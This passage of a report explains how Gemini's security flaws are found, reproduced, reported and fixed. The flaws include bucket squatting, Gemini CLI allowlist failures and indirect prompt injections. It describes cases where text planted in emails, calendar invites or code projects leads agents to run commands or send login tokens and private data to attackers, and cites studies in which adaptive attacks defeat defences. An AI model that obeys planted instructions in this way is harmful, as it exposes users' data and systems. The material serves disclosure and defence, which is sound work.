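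Google responded by tightening the limits on Gemini's commands, hiding the login file from Gemini and narrowing the permission in the setup script. The last two changes help even if the allowlist fails again. The tool should also run no commands when the allowlist is missing, since otherwise a spelling mistake could allow every command.

### Reproducing, scoring and repairing these flaws

A tester can check the Vertex AI flaw by creating the bucket in one test account and uploading a model from another. A vulnerable version will send the file to the wrong bucket every time. Prompt injections are less predictable. Carta and Gardner tried to use one to reach a more privileged version of Gemini's sandbox, and it worked only occasionally. They suspected that this sandbox would let them read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's staff had to examine the software to settle the question.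 They found that the sandbox could not call the relevant function.

Testers can also read much of this software, since Gemini CLI is open source and the Vertex AI software runs on customers' computers. Hadad used a language model to search the code for places where a guessable name led to a cloud resource, and says work that once took days is now much faster. Lisichkin's automated testing tool, which also uses a language model, found the third allowlist failure while attempting something else. Such flaws may therefore become easier for both attackers and bug hunters to find.

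Flaws are easier to score when the relevant facts are in the code and nobody has to estimate how persuasive a piece of text is. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) gives the first Vertex AI flaw 7.7 out of 10. The score reflects that an attacker needs no account with the victim, that the bucket must not exist yet, and that the victim has to use the software in the normal way.

Google's advisory on the command-line flaws of April 2026 gives a single score, 10.0, to two kinds of problem, one found by Meged and the other by Lisichkin. The score is based partly on a judgement that the attack is not complex. That is clearly right for Meged's settings flaw, which worked without the model, but more debatable for Lisichkin's, because he later wrote that the injection in a similar attack succeeds only by chance. Pillar attributes the critical rating to its own finding, but the CVE entry issued in June describes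 only the settings flaw.

Even for that flaw, the scores differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under version 4 of CVSS and 7.8 under version 3, whereas Google's advisory gave 10.0 under version 3. The assessor who gave the lower score may have treated the attack as local, because the malicious file has to be on the computer where the tool runs.

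Unlike prompt injection, a software flaw can be repaired by adding a definite rule, such as a check on who owns a bucket, and testing whether the program follows it. But the repairs described here were often too narrow. Google corrected one use of the predictable bucket name and left another, and it enforced the allowlist under one name while its own workflow used an older one. According to xplo1t-sec, other users of the same computer could read a file of login details, and an earlier fix applied only when the tool created the file, so it did nothing for people who already had one. After a repair, it is worth looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

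### Where software flaws and prompt injection meet

In the command-line attacks, an injection provided the way in and a software flaw determined how much damage followed. A software flaw can also provide the way in for an injection. Amiad found another case of bucket squatting in Gemini Enterprise, CVE-2026-1727, which Google has since fixed. The product placed company data in a bucket with a predictable name before making it available to the assistant. An attacker who owned the bucket could have read and changed the data, and so inserted instructions for Gemini into the company's own records without sending an email or sharing a document.

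A flaw in the programming tool Cursor shows how an assistant can make an older feature dangerous. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, can run a small program automatically when someone switches to another version of a project. In the attack, described by The Hacker News, a user downloaded a malicious project and asked Cursor to explain it. Cursor's agent followed instructions in the project to switch versions in a hidden folder, which started the attacker's program. Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at Novee, attributed the flaw more to the way Git's features interact than to Cursor's own code. Git had worked this way for years, but a person reading a project would have had little reason to switch versions in a hidden folder.

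Lisichkin's second investigation gives some idea of how much a software flaw adds to an injection. Before he discovered that the allowlist had failed, he tried to steal the login file using only the two tools on the list, one that read files and one that printed text. Gemini had to copy a token of more than 3,000 characters exactly, and the token would work only until the job finished. After many attempts, he had about 900 characters. Once he knew that Gemini could run any command, he needed only one to send the whole file to his server.

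## Proving a finding and writing the report

A prompt injection that works once may fail repeatedly when tried again. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the same email and question can lead to different answers or tool calls.

According to Google's 2024 review, the staff who receive reports try to reproduce an attack before passing it to a product team. If they fail, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying. Even a well-written report with a clear screen recording is sometimes not enough.

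Results can also vary for reasons other than chance. Closely related Gemini models can respond differently to the same text, and Google adjusts its models over time, so a flaw may disappear and later come back. Programmers who call a model directly can set its randomness to zero and fix the random seed, which makes the answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical ones.

### How many tries are enough

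If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries don't affect one another, a single try fails with probability 1 − p and all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. It takes 299 tries to raise that chance to 95 percent.

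| True success rate | Chance of a success within 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 40% | over 99.99% | 6 |

Stating an attack's success rate helps the vendor interpret a failure to reproduce it. Suppose the report gives a rate of 40 percent and Google's staff then fail 20 times in a row. At that rate, only about one in 27,000 runs of 20 attempts would fail every time, so they should look for a difference between the two set-ups or doubt the report. If the report gives no rate, the same 20 failures mean little, because an attack with a 1 percent success rate has an 82 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row.

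The stated rate is itself an estimate. A tester with 8 successes in 20 tries has observed 40 percent, but the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count, uses the observed rate r, the number of tries n, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

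With r = 0.4 and n = 20, this becomes (0.496 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192, or about 22 to 61 percent. Eight successes therefore show that the attack didn't work by chance alone, but not whether it meets OpenAI's 50 percent requirement, since an attack that works half the time would produce eight or fewer successes in about a quarter of such experiments. With 40 successes in 100 tries, the interval would narrow to between 31 and just under 50 percent.

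An attack that fails in all 20 tries may still work. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 16 percent, and an attack that works one time in ten fails 20 times in a row about 12 percent of the time. For the same reason, 20 failed attempts after a repair can't show that the flaw is gone.

A tester who stops when the results look good, or reports only the best of several batches, will overstate the rate, so it is better to set the number of tries beforehand and count every one. Each try should start in a new chat with the account restored to its original state, because earlier answers and saved facts can influence later answers. The interval covers only chance variation within one set-up and can't be used to predict results with another model or in another language.

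Few testers can run 299 tries without exceeding a vendor's traffic limits. For a rare effect, it is sensible to report the count so far and let the vendor run the remaining tests on its own systems.

### Telling a leak from a hallucination

A model can also invent the evidence. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes a suspected leak in the Gemini API, the interface other programs use to access the model. hCaptcha makes the tests that websites use to keep out bots. Its researchers deliberately triggered an error, and the reply contained what looked like a stranger's notebook of code and results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

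The researchers had sent nothing about programming, so the model was not continuing their topic. They also searched the web for the distinctive passages, in case the model had memorised them from its training data, and found no match. Neither check is conclusive, because a model can hallucinate about a subject nobody raised and a search engine doesn't cover everything in the model's training data.

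The notebook contained better evidence. It loaded a component from a module that doesn't exist, and it used a model to make predictions after a message that training had run out of memory. One of its tables would have held 40,000 × 146,144 numbers, or about 47 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which is more than most computers could handle. A hallucination seems the most likely cause of these contradictions, although a person could also produce them by editing a notebook after running it. Google couldn't reproduce the result and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination. hCaptcha accepts that this is possible, and points out that a vendor should be able to check by searching its records for the prompt.

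Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting a random string in the victim's test account. Twelve random letters and digits allow 36^12, or nearly 5 billion billion, combinations, so a model that repeats the string must have read it somewhere. The tester has to keep the string out of the attack text and the conversation, because otherwise the model could have read it there.

A second precaution is to repeat the test with the malicious instructions removed. This matters most when the model might produce the result anyway, such as a wrong phone number. If 20 runs with the instructions give eight wrong numbers and 20 runs without them give none, the instructions are almost certainly the cause. If they had no effect, all eight wrong numbers would land in the runs with the instructions by chance only about once in 600 experiments.

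### What a useful report contains

Google's *Help us quickly reproduce the bug* warns testers that they may know the product better than the person who handles the report. Google has hundreds or even thousands of applications, with different versions, account types and sharing settings. The page compares two reports about an imaginary service called Fuzzy Bunnies. The confusing report includes only the claim that the service will run an attacker's code, while the usable one also lists the page to visit, the button to click, the text to enter and the button that sends it.

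Reports of prompt injections need more detail than that. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the tester accessed it. For example, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product such as Cursor, and the same model may have an extended thinking mode switched on or off. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name and collect other details as free text, if at all. Google's form also uses free text for these details, so testers have to remember to include them.

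| Item | What to include | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The exact feature, such as the side panel in Docs | The vendor can find the responsible team |
| Model and version | The name on the screen, or a note that none appears | Related models behave differently |
| Access route | Website, phone app, API or another company's product | Each route may use different instructions and tools |
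| Location | The country where the test took place | Features and legal duties vary |
| Account state | Account type, language, connected apps, saved facts, changed settings | Any of these can alter the context |
| Steps | Numbered actions from a new chat, with the exact text and the time of each run | Staff can repeat the test and find the logs |
| Success count | Successes and total tries, with and without the instructions | Staff know how many failures to expect |
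| Harm to a victim | What the attacker gains and what the victim has to do | The vendor can judge severity |
| Suggested repair | A step that the vendor could block | The product team has somewhere to start |

Testers often neglect to explain the harm a flaw could cause. In *Write down the attack scenario*, Google asks them to describe who would exploit the flaw, how, and what they would gain, rather than repeat the steps for reproducing it. Google once received an accurate report that its version of SAML, a standard for logging in to several services at once, departed from one part of a 300-page specification. Staff puzzled for a long time over how an attacker could use the discrepancy.

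Writing the scenario can also keep a tester from sending a weak report. Suppose Gemini reveals a meeting's details to an attacker who was invited to it. The attacker could already read those details in the calendar, so there is no leak to report. Google's *Improving Your Reports* says that staff sort reports faster when the reports identify the affected component and include a developed scenario and clear steps.

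Dark Reading's *Google Debuts Quality Ratings for Security Bug Disclosures* (2023) reports that when Google introduced quality ratings for Android reports, it also asked for a root cause analysis and evidence that an attacker can reach the flawed code (reachability). Outsiders can often find the root cause of a flaw in ordinary software by reading the code, but they usually can't find the cause of a model's behaviour this way. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that a reporter could know whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions had caused a problem in a closed system.

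A suggested fix is more useful if it changes the software around the model. Google has already tried training the model to ignore hidden instructions, but a product team can make and test a specific change, such as having Gemini ask the user before it posts a comment. The tester should present the fix as a suggestion, since a change that looks simple from outside may break something else.

The report should also mention whether the tester has told anyone else or plans to publish soon. Vendors and coordinators said this was critical for deciding what to handle first, yet of the 12 systems in the survey, only Google's and CERT's include this question on their forms.

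Google advises testers to repeat the attack from their written steps before sending the report, which exposes anything missing. Having a colleague repeat it with a fresh pair of test accounts would be an even better check. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* tells Chrome's security staff that AI-written reports tend to bury the vital information, so a tester who drafts with a chatbot should cut the draft heavily. A good report can earn a higher reward.

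### Two summaries of one finding

Consider an invented flaw in the Gemini panel beside Google Docs. A weak report might begin:

> Critical zero-click vulnerability in Gemini! A malicious document hijacks the AI and steals all the victim's data. Millions of users are at risk. See the attached video.

A strong report of the same flaw might begin:

> Someone who shares a Google Doc with a user can obtain text from one of that user's private files. When the user asks the Gemini panel to summarise the document, instructions hidden in it can make Gemini copy the private text into a comment without asking for confirmation. The document's owner can then read the comment. In tests between two personal accounts in the UK, a random phrase from a private file appeared in the comment in 8 of 20 new chats, and in none of 20 chats with the instructions removed.

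The weak summary makes claims that the test can't support. The victim has to ask for a summary, so the attack isn't zero-click. The tester obtained one phrase from one file, which doesn't show that an attacker could take everything. "Millions" is a guess at how many people use the product, and most of them will never open the attacker's document. Google's staff would have to watch the video to find out which product is involved.

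Staff can tell from the strong summary that the finding belongs with sensitive data exfiltration and that the data gets out through the comment. Including the success rate makes the report more credible, even though it may look weaker than a claim that the attack always works. At a 40 percent success rate, the first three tries will all fail about 22 percent of the time. Staff might give up at that point if they hadn't read "8 of 20" and expected the attack to work every time.

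The full report would then list the accounts' settings and the steps, and might suggest that Gemini require confirmation before posting any comment. It should also state what the tester didn't establish, such as whether the attacker needs to know the private file's name.

### When one flaw affects several vendors

Text that misleads one assistant often misleads others, because all language models share a basic weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher might spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations.

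It helps to first work out which companies can fix the flaw. For example, hidden instructions in a project might make a programming tool run a command without asking the user, and the tool might use another company's model. The toolmaker should get the first report because it can add a confirmation step. If the same text also works in the model maker's own assistant, that is a separate flaw, and the model maker needs its own report.

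The tester should repeat the attack in each product, with test accounts and under that vendor's rules, and give each vendor its own success count. Assuming that a flaw in one product also affects others wastes people's time. Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, for example, did not work on Codex or Claude.

It is usually best to inform all affected vendors on the same day and tell each that others are involved. Otherwise, the first company to release a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against products whose makers don't know about it.

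Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed bounties don't make clear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to another affected company. Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks explicitly allows this, although it pays nothing. Anyone who suspects that a jailbreak works on several companies' models should get written clarification before joining a closed bounty.

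A coordinator can take over much of the work. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It accepts reports about any vendor's product, including anonymous ones, contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on a disclosure date and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. Mozilla's 0DIN does similar work for AI systems and also runs a bounty.

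A coordinator is most useful when the tester can't tell which vendors are affected. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' products share it. A coordinator adds little when the flaw is in a single Google product, and a tester who wants a reward should use Google's own form.

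Companies could also warn each other about flaws. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to do so, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, so a tester can't count on one vendor to inform the rest.

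### FLARE-AI

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* called for a standard report for AI flaws and a central organisation to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is an attempt to build part of this. Its developers released it on 1 July 2026 and presented their paper that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

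Longpre and colleagues based the design partly on their survey of 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Their forms differ widely in length:

| System | Reports accepted about | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty on Bugcrowd | OpenAI | 4 | 7 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any vendor | 9 | 10 |
| Google's AI VRP | Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
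| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | Any vendor | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any vendor | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any vendor | 6 | 17–30 |

More fields don't necessarily cover more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of the kinds the survey counted, while an OECD framework covers 21 with 29 fields.

The survey identified five design problems:

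- Researchers struggle to find the right channel or learn what will happen to a report. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymity.
- It is often unclear which findings a system accepts, and organisations classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways.
- Forms collect different information and often omit what developers need to reproduce a flaw.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, and those that do have no common format that software can read.
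- Most systems give no guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including one at Google, and 14 were academics. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted plenty of detail. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team changed it where the researchers got stuck.

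The resulting form adapts to the answers. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a person can fill in up to 30.

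FLARE-AI then produces a file that both people and software can read. It suggests recipients based on the products named in the report, and the tester decides who should receive it. Testers can also download the file and send it themselves, without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. The suggested recipients may include public databases, which the design limits to public information, but anyone reporting an unrepaired flaw should check the list before sending.

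Researchers can report a flaw through VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

A structured form can't ensure correct answers. The sample report in the paper describes researchers extracting part of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. It also classifies this research result as a real-world incident. A vendor's staff would still have to read the description and ask questions.

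Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination. The trial sessions showed that some questions on the form were confusing, but they did not compare it with existing forms, and Longpre and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the system was still a demonstration at its launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations. A tester who selects a dozen recipients may therefore still have to contact most of them directly.

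## How Google sorts reports and repairs Gemini

Google's security engineers read each report first and decide whether it describes a real flaw. If it does, they rate its severity and pass it to the team responsible for the product. A panel sets the reward while that team works on a repair. The reporter receives only occasional short messages during this process.

### One report from receipt to repair

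Tenable published the dates of those messages for the flaw in Gemini's browsing tool that could send a user's saved information to an outside server.

| Date (2025) | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 0 | Tenable reports the flaw |
| 17 April | 1 | Google confirms receipt and classifies the flaw as an "Abuse Risk" |
| 6 May | 20 | Tenable asks for news, and Google has none |
| 25–27 May | 39–41 | Tenable asks again, with the same result |
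| 5 June | 50 | Google assigns severity S2 |
| 12 June | 57 | Google awards a bounty |
| 16–17 June | 61–62 | Tenable asks whether the flaw is fixed, and Google replies that the product team is working on it |
| 18 June | 63 | Google announces the repair |
| 19 June | 64 | Tenable confirms that the attack no longer works |

Google classified the flaw as an abuse risk because its Abuse VRP still handled AI reports at the time. The label also indicates the kind of repair needed, since Google's Abuse VRP rules distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and needs protections around it. Gemini's users want it to open web pages, so Google couldn't simply remove the browsing tool.

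The "S2" in Tenable's log is a grade on Google's general severity scale, where a lower number means a more serious flaw. It is different from the AI VRP's category S2, sensitive data exfiltration, which Google introduced four months later.

Seven weeks passed between the classification and the severity rating, and the log doesn't show what Google did in between. According to Google's Abuse VRP rules, such reports can take longer than a week because staff have to review existing defences and work out how a real attack would proceed and why someone would attempt it. They also estimate the possible financial loss, the harm to privacy and the number of users at risk.

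*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google staff handle each new attack. They reproduce it, check whether they already know about it, record its technique and impact in a catalogue, and assign it to the people who can fix it. The catalogue also includes attacks found by Google's own testers and automated tools, and attacks that outsiders have published. An outside tester can therefore miss out on a reward because Google has already found the same attack, even if nobody outside the company has seen it.

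Tenable received its reward six days before Google announced the repair. The panel judges the finding and doesn't need to wait for the product team to fix it, so a payment doesn't mean that users are safe. Tenable asked about the repair separately, then tested it by repeating the attack.

### Too many reports

Anyone can now use a language model to write a competent-looking vulnerability report in minutes, but an engineer still has to check whether it is true. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounty, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality.

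Suppose a team receives 50 reports a week, of which 10 are valid, and spends an hour on each. It spends five hours for every real flaw it finds. If another 200 invalid reports arrive, that rises to 25 hours, and the valid reports wait longer.

A false report of a prompt injection can be especially time-consuming to reject, because a few failed attempts to reproduce the attack can't disprove a claim that an email occasionally makes Gemini leak data. With ordinary software, an engineer may be able to disprove a claim by showing that the program never runs the code in question.

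Accurate reports can overwhelm a team too, if many people find the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes him as saying that different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages and pointing out that someone had already fixed the flaw. Requiring stricter proof would do little to reduce duplicate reports, since each reporter might well be able to prove the finding.

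Several programmes responded by stopping payments. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their bounty at the end of January 2026. According to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, they had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, said that many such reports took considerable effort to disprove. The project also won't help researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else. Ending the bounty removes the financial motive for careless reports, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to spend weeks on curl's code.

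Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported in early May that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, had also stopped taking submissions.

Press accounts often add Intel to this list. According to dcod.ch's *Google suspend son bug bounty open source submergé par l'IA* (2026), Intel ended cash rewards on the bounty platform Intigriti in mid-September. Intel gave no reason, so its decision is weak evidence about AI-generated reports.

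### How Google changed its own programmes

Google's changes to its Chrome and Android rewards, which Paganini described on 3 May 2026, aimed to influence what people report. For Chrome, Google cut the base reward for a memory safety flaw to $500 and offered more to finders who could show that an attacker could reach and exploit the flawed code. It also ended the bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for flaws that let an attacker read and change memory at will or run code remotely. Paganini attributes that decision to the volume of AI-generated reports. Kovacs reported that Google partly reversed the cuts to Chrome's rewards in October.

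Google prefers short Chrome reports with a working test case. It explained that AI had made long write-ups easy to produce and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. It plans to release special versions of Chrome that make these test cases easier to build. These rules apply to conventional software flaws. A report about Gemini still needs the account settings, the number of successful attempts and a plausible victim, because Google can't work these out from a test case alone.

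Most of the Android changes raised rewards for difficult attacks. An attack on the Pixel's security chip that needs no action from the owner now pays up to $750,000 even if it doesn't survive a restart, up from $500,000. Stealing data from the phone's secure hardware pays up to $375,000, up from $250,000. Google also narrowed the programme to components it maintains. It accepts flaws elsewhere in the Linux kernel, the core of the Android system, only if the finder proves that an attacker could exploit them on Android or a Google device. Despite the cuts, Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

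In March 2026 Google complained that its open-source programme was receiving reports with hallucinated explanations and reports of genuine coding mistakes that had almost no effect on security, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026). Google stopped paying for certain flaws in less important projects and asked for stronger proof in other cases, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual input until they crash. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google only demands better evidence.

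That was evidently not enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, including the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.

Several routes remain open:

- Google is still handling reports that people submitted before 1 October.
- It still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern ways to tamper with software before users receive it. dcod.ch gives leaked signing keys and flaws in automated build systems as examples.
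- The Cloud VRP may accept a flaw in some open-source code if it affects a Google Cloud product.
- The Patch Rewards Program pays up to $15,000 for security improvements to Google's open-source projects.

In an earlier version of its reward table, Google offered up to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise of a flagship project and up to $7,500 for a product flaw. The pause therefore does not cover reports of the flaws that could do the most damage.

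Nobody outside Google knows how long the closure will last. TechRadar said it would last until the end of the year, and ITPro said until at least the first quarter of 2027. In its notice, Google promises an update in that quarter but does not promise to reopen then.

The pause covers only product vulnerabilities in the open-source programme, and Google encouraged researchers to submit to its other programmes instead. The AI VRP has been a separate programme since October 2025, so the pause does not affect it and people can report flaws in the Gemini apps as before. Later coverage also concerns the open-source programme, including *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 12 October 2026).

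Gemini CLI is a less obvious case because it is both open source and an AI product. A flaw that let a stranger alter its source code would probably count as a supply-chain flaw, and Google still accepts reports of those. Someone who finds an ordinary programming error in the tool should check the current rules before choosing a form.

Google's engineers also have to handle flaws that its own AI tools find. One tool, PageBreak, has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in Google's web apps. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says the combined volume from inside and outside Google has left the company "completely overwhelmed" and is affecting Android repairs. GrapheneOS depends on those repairs, so it is well placed to notice delays, but it can't see Google's internal workload.

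### Removing a cause or lowering a rate

Once the product team has a valid report, it can remove something the attack needs or make the attack less likely to succeed. After Tenable reported its findings, Google stopped showing clickable links in summaries of server logs, so an attacker can no longer use those links to carry data out, however persuasive the planted text is. The ownership check on storage buckets also removes something an attack needs. Narrowing a permission doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what a successful one can reach.

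Training Gemini to ignore instructions in emails is a repair of the second kind. It makes users safer but doesn't rule the attack out. Google needs such repairs because it can't remove everything an attack depends on, since an assistant has to read outsiders' text to be useful for email.

Gavish groups Google's defences differently. He calls user confirmation, link cleaning and limits on combinations of tools "deterministic", meaning that ordinary software applies a fixed rule. Google can change these rules through a central policy system faster than it can retrain a model, but they don't necessarily fix the underlying flaw. One of his examples is a filter that blocks text matching a particular pattern. It can stop a known attack within hours, but an attacker may get around it by rephrasing a sentence. Google should follow a stopgap like this with a broader repair.

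Google also uses each reported attack to prepare for similar ones. A system called Simula generates variations on it, and staff divide these into two sets. They train the defences on one set and test them on the other, so that a defence can't do well by memorising its training examples. A single report can therefore improve Google's protection against many attacks that the finder never tried. But every variation starts from an attack that somebody has already discovered.

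### The layers around Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes defences against theft through malicious emails. Some act before the model reads the email. Gmail first blocks most spam and known malware. Classifiers, which are models trained for a narrow sorting task, then check the material Gemini has retrieved for malicious instructions. If only one of several emails looks dangerous, the software can drop it and answer from the rest, but it blocks the answer if they all look dangerous.

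A stricter classifier will block more attacks like Miggo's calendar invitation, but it will also discard more harmless requests, such as the bake-sale organiser's request to reply by Friday.

Google then adds reminders to the context that the model should carry out the user's task and ignore instructions in the retrieved material. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement". The reminders are easy to add and change, but they are only text in the same context as the attack, so the model can still fail to follow them.

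Google also uses adversarial training, in which it shows Gemini examples of attacks and rewards it for continuing with the user's request. This protection is part of the model, so developers get it even in products that lack Google's other defenses. Google credits the training with making Gemini 2.5 much more resistant to attacks than earlier versions.

If the model still follows the attacker's instructions, other layers limit the damage. Gemini's software doesn't display images from outside addresses, which closes the route through which data leaked from Bard. It also removes suspicious links, partly by using Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. Blocking all outside images is the stronger rule because it doesn't depend on judging whether an address is dangerous, and an attacker's new website may look harmless at first.

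Gemini asks the user to confirm some actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Ordinary software enforces this step, so planted text shouldn't be able to bypass it, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong. Someone who has just asked Gemini to tidy up Saturday's calendar may approve a deletion without reading the list of events. Google needs to reserve these requests for actions that matter, since people who see them constantly will stop reading them.

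When a defence stops an attack, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to an explanation. The notice may warn the user about the sender, but it can't undo anything.

Workspace Studio, which lets employees build automated agents, needs somewhat different protection because nobody may be watching when an agent runs. Google says its defences include administrator controls and separate identities for agents. Another check, called self-reflection, compares the original request, the material the agent has read and the output to see whether the agent has strayed from its task. This could catch an attack whose wording looked harmless, if its effect on the agent was visible.

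### How well Gemini resisted Google's own attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes how Google tests the model. Testers give Gemini a simulated conversation that includes private information, such as a passport number, and then have it read an email containing an attack. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a tool call that sends that information to the attacker.

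Automated attackers then improve the email. In one method, a second language model proposes wording and revises it based on how close it came to success. Another method starts with a plain request and adds random tokens, keeping those that make Gemini more likely to comply. Google runs these adaptive attacks continuously against old, current and future versions of Gemini to check whether a new model is more vulnerable to them than the one it replaces.

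The paper reports that a defence cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 92 percent to 18 percent, but an attack that could adapt still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. A company that tested only the fixed attack would conclude that it had prevented four-fifths of the successful attacks, even though an attacker willing to revise the email could still expect to succeed.

With a second layer of defence, the attack success rate was much lower, at 6.2 percent. This supports Google's decision to combine defences, but the benefit of each new layer is hard to predict. Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of attacks and the model follows 30 percent of those that reach it. If the two defences failed independently, 6 percent of attacks would succeed (0.2 × 0.3). But an attacker who tests against both defences can look for wording that gets past both, and may succeed far more often.

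The 6 and 94 percent figures come from simulated conversations in which the attacker could practise on the model, and they measure one kind of theft. They don't estimate what share of Gemini's users would lose data. A real attacker may have fewer chances to practise and would also have to get past Gmail's filters. However, the test gives little information about attacks that delete appointments or plant false memories.

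### What other researchers have measured

Other teams have also found that defences look much stronger against attacks that don't change. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. In one comparison, human attackers eventually succeeded in every scenario, while a static attack succeeded in none.

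*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. An automated attacker learned from each failure over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its default safety settings on, revealed all the secrets in its context within 10 rounds.

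The defence that worked was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for controls outside the model, but filtering is easier when the developer knows in advance which secrets to look for, and Gemini has no list of the private sentences in a person's mailbox. A filter on answers also wouldn't stop an injection that deletes a file or sends data through a tool.

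*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was among the more capable models, and the study found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack.

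*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded in one set of tasks, which involved legal documents and confidential correspondence. Where it gives two figures, the researchers ran the model in two agent programs.

| Model | Successful indirect attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% and 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% and 59.1% |
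| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% |
| OSS-120B | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% and 12.5% |

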